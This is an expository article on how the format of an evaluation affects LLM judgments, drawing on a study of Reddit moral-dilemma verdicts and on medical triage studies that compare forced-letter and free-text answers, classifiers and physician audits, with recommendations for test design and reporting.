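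Verdicts also shifted in the same direction under the structured formats, which involve no classifier, but the shift was weaker. Subtracting the open prompt's verdict changes from the study's total for all formats leaves 940 that excuse the narrator and 295 that blame him. Some of the 940 probably come from the use of a balanced sample, which contains far more narrator-blaming verdicts than ordinary posts do and so leaves more room for changes that excuse him. This difference also complicates the study's comparison with content edits, which moved 5,426 verdicts toward blame and 3,283 away from it. Those edits covered the full set of posts, where most original verdicts already excused the narrator.

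Comparing the open and structured formats avoids most of this problem because both used the same sample. Verdict changes that excused the narrator outnumbered those that blamed the narrator by nearly 8 to 1 with the open prompt and by about 3 to 1 with the structured formats. The shift toward excusing the narrator is therefore the best-supported result for the open prompt, although its exact size is uncertain.

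The human readers found No Verdict in 15% to 19% of the audited replies, which also gives good reason to believe that open replies withhold a verdict more often than forced choices do. The 21.0% figure is less certain. If the classifier overused No Verdict as much in the main data as in the audit, the true rate would be about 8% to 10%, but that estimate is also unreliable because the audit included extra ambiguous replies.

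The 55% flip rate is harder to interpret because it combines changed judgments, withheld judgments, sampling noise and misreadings. The ranking of the models is less reliable still, because the classifier may read one model's style better than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In his tests, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models could reverse which model appeared more accurate. A researcher would need to audit each model's replies separately before concluding that Qwen's 69% reflects less stable judgments than GPT-4.1's 47%.

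## Separating the causes with matched formats: the medical triage case

The open prompt in the Reddit study removed the request for a judgment, the labels and the parser at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change caused the flips. A dispute over medical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) led to an experiment that comes closer to changing such elements separately.

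### The 51.6% result

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that gives health advice. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. They ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient passed on someone else's false reassurance or alarm, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as insurance.

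ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. The prompt used an explanation-first forced choice, with a short explanation, then one letter, then a confidence rating. The model had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

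Three physicians had set the reference level for each vignette. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the emergencies, choosing a less urgent level than the physicians had, in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). In all 33, it chose C instead of D.

The 64 responses cover only four vignettes. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, with one of each including measurements and one omitting them. The under-triage rate for asthma was 81% with measurements and 94% without, while for DKA it was 31% with measurements and 0% without. The overall rate of 51.6% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points if the 64 responses were independent, but about 22 points if each vignette counted as one observation. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128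 responses. Pooling both sets would give an under-triage rate of 17%.

Before publication, a reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely and mapping its replies to the four levels, and also questioned the small number of emergencies (*Peer Review File*, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed-letter answer made the results reproducible and left less to interpretation. They tested no other prompts, but acknowledged that open-ended answers might be more hedged. They also argued that real patients give less complete information, so performance in normal use was unlikely to be better.

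An OpenAI spokesperson also objected that the test didn't reflect typical use, because people are meant to continue the conversation and add context instead of relying on a single response (Advisory Board, 2026).

### Study 1: the same asthma case with and without a forced letter

In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested the format objection in two studies. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in their region, so they used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

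Study 1 used language models to generate 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. The main test of format kept the content of an asthma emergency fixed and varied whether models had to answer with a letter or in free text. A third condition restored all the original study's restrictions. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Forced letter | Free text | All restrictions |
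|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 12 of 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Sampling noise can't explain differences this large. But they come from one case in one wording, and other results in the same study changed considerably with the wording. While the models still had to answer with a letter, rewriting the asthma case in a patient's language raised GPT-5.2 from 0 to 4 correct answers out of 5 and lowered Claude Opus from 5 to 0. In the shortest version, all five models chose emergency care every time.

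The pattern across models did not hold for the original study's asthma vignette either. On the symptoms-only version, with the original prompts, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 variants and Claude Opus in only 7. The table therefore shows that forcing a model to answer with a letter can cause under-triage, but not which models this generally affects.

The letter assigned to each answer may also matter. Emergency care was A in Study 1's scenarios but D in the original study. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (2026), a companion paper on open-weight models, found that multiple choice lowered the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model. Shuffling which letter stood for which triage level brought its accuracy back to what it was with free text. Multiple choice improved the accuracy of a 12-billion-parameter model.

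Across all 17 scenarios and five models, accuracy rose from 63.6% with the full set of restrictions to 70.1% in free text. The first version of the paper concluded that forcing models to answer with a letter was the main cause of failure. After Study 2, Fraile Navarro and colleagues narrowed the title and conclusions.

### Study 2: four formats on the original vignettes

Study 2 used all 60 original vignettes and six models. The researchers rewrote each vignette as a message from a patient, keeping the facts. A physician reviewed the rewrites and judged that 8 of the 60 didn't signal the same urgency as the original. The researchers replaced these eight, which included one of the four emergencies.

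They then combined the two wordings with two kinds of output. The percentages are the share of answers that matched the reference level.

| Wording of the case | Letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% (exact published prompt) | 80.6% (same text with the scaffold removed) |
| Patient's message | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Each pair of neighbouring cells comes close to isolating one change.

| Comparison | What changes | Difference in accuracy |
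|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt to scaffold removed | Answer instructions and readout | −1.2 points |
| Patient's message, letter to free text | Answer instructions and readout | −5.7 points |
| Exact prompt to patient's message with a letter | Wording, and whether the model explains itself | +2.6 points |
| Scaffold removed to patient's message in free text | Wording | −1.9 points |

Accuracy dropped only when patient language and free text were combined. When the models had to give a letter, they were more accurate with the patient's language than with the original wording. The interaction, calculated in the same way as the one for the placement and syntax of instructions, is −4.5 points. A researcher who compared only the exact prompt with the patient's message in free text would have found a drop of 3.1 points and might have blamed the patient's language.

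The scaffold-removed figure comes from one run per model and vignette, and the others from two. On matching runs, the exact prompt scored 81.4%, so removing the scaffold lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two classifiers used on the free text was larger, with accuracy without the scaffold at 78.9% under one and 82.2% under the other.

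The two letter conditions also differ in their answer instructions. With the exact prompt, the model must give an explanation and a confidence rating, while the patient's message ends with an instruction to reply with only one letter. Some of the 2.6-point gain could come from dropping the explanation. A fifth condition, the patient's message followed by the original answer instructions, would show whether it does.

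The p-values are probably too small, because the statistical tests treat the answers as independent even though many concern the same vignettes and the vignettes themselves come in pairs. In the comparison between the letter and free-text versions of the patient's message, 68 answers were right only with the letter and 22 only in free text, which gives a p-value of about one in a million. Fraile Navarro and colleagues plan to correct for this dependence by resampling whole cases.

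### Why the direction reversed

Free text improved accuracy by 6.4 points in Study 1, while free text with patient language lowered it by 3.1 points in Study 2. Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. Study 1 used different and often sparser cases. It also removed the system prompt and the answer format together. Finally, classifiers had to reduce free-text advice to one of four levels, which appears to have lowered accuracy in Study 2.

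The third reason can't explain the reversal by itself, because classifiers read the free text in both studies and neither study needed them for the letters. The 3.1-point drop also understates the reversal. Study 1 compared patient-style messages with and without the scaffold. In the closest comparison in Study 2, which also kept the patient's message and changed the output, free text lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

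The cases and the scaffolds are therefore the likelier explanations. The scaffold in Study 1 restricted the model to the information in the message and told it not to ask questions, while Study 2 used the patient's message and added only a request for an answer letter. The cases determine which errors are possible. Requiring a letter lowers accuracy when the model would clearly recommend emergency care in prose but picks a lower level from the list, as three models did in Study 1's asthma test. It raises accuracy when the model picks the reference level from the list but gives advice in prose that a classifier places lower. Most of the emergencies in Study 2 were of this second kind.

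### The same emergencies under each format

The next table gives how often the recorded verdict was D on the four emergency vignettes. Where the two classifiers gave different totals, the table shows both.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original study | Exact prompt | Patient's message, letter | Scaffold removed | Patient's message, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKA, with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
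| DKA, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 51.6% | 16.7% | 20.8% | 35.4% | 50.0% |

When the patient's message was in free text, the under-triage rate was 50.0%, close to the original 51.6%, but the errors fell on different vignettes. For DKA with symptoms only, ChatGPT Health always chose D, while the free-text answers often received a C. For DKA with measurements, ChatGPT Health sometimes chose C, while the free-text answers never received one. The similar totals are therefore a coincidence and don't explain the original result.

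Every free-text miss was recorded as a C. For DKA with symptoms only, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. For asthma with symptoms only, they advised being seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or the emergency department. The scale has no level for "today". C allows a wait of 24 to 48 hours, and D means going to the emergency department now. The classifiers were told to record the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it, so they recorded this advice as C.

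When the same models had to choose a letter for the same DKA message, they chose D every time. One explanation is that the models round same-day advice up to D, while the classifiers round it down to C. ChatGPT Health may also have rounded down, since it chose C, the less urgent level, 72.7% of the time on the original study's borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either C or D.

The 35.4% under-triage rate for the scaffold-removed prompt is an average across two classifiers, and reporting it alone would hide how much they differ. The counts in the table give a rate of 46% with one classifier's labels and 25% with the other's. Nearly all of this gap comes from six replies about DKA with symptoms only. One classifier labelled one of these replies D, and the other labelled five of them D.

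The 16.7% for the exact prompt also shouldn't be compared with the full 51.6%, because Study 2 used one reference variant of each vignette, without the 16 combinations of patient details. On those reference variants, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies (25%). That was the asthma vignette, which the other models also got wrong most often.

Free text also let the models leave the decision open. Fraile Navarro and colleagues searched the 720 free-text replies to patients' messages for typical phrases. In about 60%, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on information the model didn't have, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. These counts are rough because nobody checked them by hand. The companion paper labeled such replies separately as "deferred" and found that they explained little of the format gap in open-weight models. Deferred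 replies may matter more for the larger models in Study 2, where conditional advice was the most common kind.

### What the clinician's audit found

The two classifiers disagreed on 11.5% of labels in Study 2. To see which was right, a physician on the team checked a sample of 24 free-text replies that included extra difficult ones, then returned to the 15 contested replies. For each of these, the physician recorded separately what the reply literally recommended and what the patient should have been told.

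In all 15 cases, the physician agreed with at least one classifier about what the model had literally recommended. This is a lenient test when the classifiers disagree, because matching either label counts as agreement. The physician's judgment of what the patient should have been told fell within the original study's accepted range in fewer than half of the cases. Most of the remaining disagreement was therefore about the right level of care, not about what the model had said.

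The distinction changes how to read the emergency results. The symptoms-only emergencies were one source of the 50.0%, and the sample included two replies to them. The physician read both replies as recommending C and considered C appropriate and safe. The physician also did not accept D as the right level for the asthma pair, which produced 28 of the original study's 33 under-triage errors.

One physician's disagreement on a small sample of hard cases is a reason to have more doctors review the four vignettes, particularly the asthma ones, but it doesn't prove that the reference levels are wrong. Three physicians set those levels using published guidelines, and they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that the asthma patient's measurements included signs of impending respiratory failure. The audit also found 20 of 23 replies safe, but the sample is too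 small and selective to establish how safe the models are.

### Separating changed advice from changed scoring

Each of the four formats draws a new response from the model, so when the model chooses the letter D in one format and its free text in another is classified as C, the model may have given different advice or the classifier may have scored the same advice differently. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Their design shows that measured accuracy depends on format, but not how much of the change came from differences in the advice.

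A follow-up question would help to separate the two. After the model has answered in free text, the researcher can show it the four levels and ask which one matches the advice it has just given. The direct letter, the follow-up letter and the classifier's label then divide the difference into two parts:

classifier's rate − direct-letter rate = (classifier's rate − follow-up rate) + (follow-up rate − direct-letter rate)

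Suppose under-triage is 21% with a direct letter, 26% with the follow-up letter and 50% according to the classifier. Changed advice accounts for 5 points of the 29-point difference between the first and last rates, and scoring accounts for the other 24. The researcher should also compare the labels reply by reply, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in these rates.

The follow-up is a new prompt and can itself change the model's recommendation. A model that advised being seen today might switch to D when given the list. Human readers therefore still have to check what the original reply recommended.

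### Running the comparison

The triage studies suggest the following conditions for anyone who wants to test a published result.

| Condition | Wording of the case | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Original scaffold |
| 2 | Original | Free text |
| 3 | User's own style | Original scaffold |
| 4 | User's own style | Free text |
| 5 | Same conversations as 2 and 4 | Follow-up question asking for a label |

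Before collecting any answers, someone who knows the subject should check that each rewrite keeps the facts and urgency of the original. The researcher should run condition 1 at least twice on every case. These runs show whether the published result holds for the models under test, and give the first noise floor. Conditions 2 to 4 also need repeated runs, and the researcher should alternate all the conditions within the same few days in case the model changes. In Study 2, the team collected 77 of 2,520 responses five months after the rest.

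If the options have letters, the researcher should shuffle which letter stands for which level in some of the runs. The researcher should also read a few dozen raw outputs before trusting the parser. In an extra experiment with longer instructions, Fraile Navarro and colleagues first used a parser that couldn't handle bold text and similar formatting, which made some models appear to exaggerate the urgency.

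Human readers should label a random sample of the free-text replies, with extra difficult ones only if the researcher records each reply's chance of selection. They need to answer three questions:

1. Which level does the reply recommend, if any?
2. Does the recommendation depend on information that the user hasn't given?
3. Which level would be right for this case?

At least two people should answer the first two questions without seeing the format, the classifier's label or the reference level. Other experts should answer the third from the case alone, so that a persuasive reply can't influence them. The third question may have no right answer for a Reddit dilemma, but the first two still apply.

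### Reporting the results

A single accuracy figure leaves out most of what the triage case showed. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, reports its results more usefully by separating the types of error. For ChatGPT-5.5, 77.3% of responses matched the reference level exactly and 88.7% were at least acceptable, while 4.7% were under-triage, 5.3% were over-triage (recommending more urgent care than necessary) and 1.3% gave no explicit recommendation. Half of the responses that did not match exactly were therefore still acceptable.

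The size and direction of errors also matter. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) numbers the levels from 1 to 4 and subtracts the reference level from the model's, so a C in place of a D counts as −1 and an A in place of a D as −3. The average difference shows whether a model tends to assign too much or too little urgency, and the average absolute difference shows how far off it usually is. The models in that study gave high confidence ratings for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged, so the ratings did not help identify those errors.

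For each format, a report should give these figures along with the noise floor, the share of conditional answers, and each classifier's results separately. It should also state how many distinct cases the main claim is based on, and give the result for each if there are only a few. If Ramaswamy and colleagues had put "four vignettes, two diagnoses" beside the 51.6% in their abstract, readers would have known how little they could conclude from it about emergencies in general.

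With these results, a researcher can start to identify the cause of a difference between formats.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of each format differ as often as the two formats do | Sampling noise |
| The follow-up label differs from the direct label by more than the noise floor | The format changed the answer, unless the follow-up question did |
| The classifier's label differs from the follow-up label, and human readers side with the model | The classifier misread the reply |
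| The classifier's label differs from the follow-up label, and human readers side with the classifier | The answer falls between categories, or the model revised it |
| Human readers and the classifier agree on what the reply recommends, but experts reject the reference level | The reference answer is in doubt |
| The difference appears with only one wording | Wording and output format interact |

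Several causes can apply to one case. For DKA with symptoms only, the models chose D from the list, the classifiers often recorded C, and the physician read the sampled advice as C. This suggests that the models' answer falls between C and D, but the models weren't asked to choose a letter after giving their advice, so the advice itself may have changed between formats. For asthma with symptoms only, most verdicts were below D in every format and the physician disputed the reference level, so the reference answer is the first thing to check.

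Scoring a conditional reply requires another turn of conversation. If a model's advice is to go to the emergency department when glucose is above a certain level, a single response can't show what it would advise once given the reading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every request for the glucose reading gets the same number, and scoring the advice that follows.
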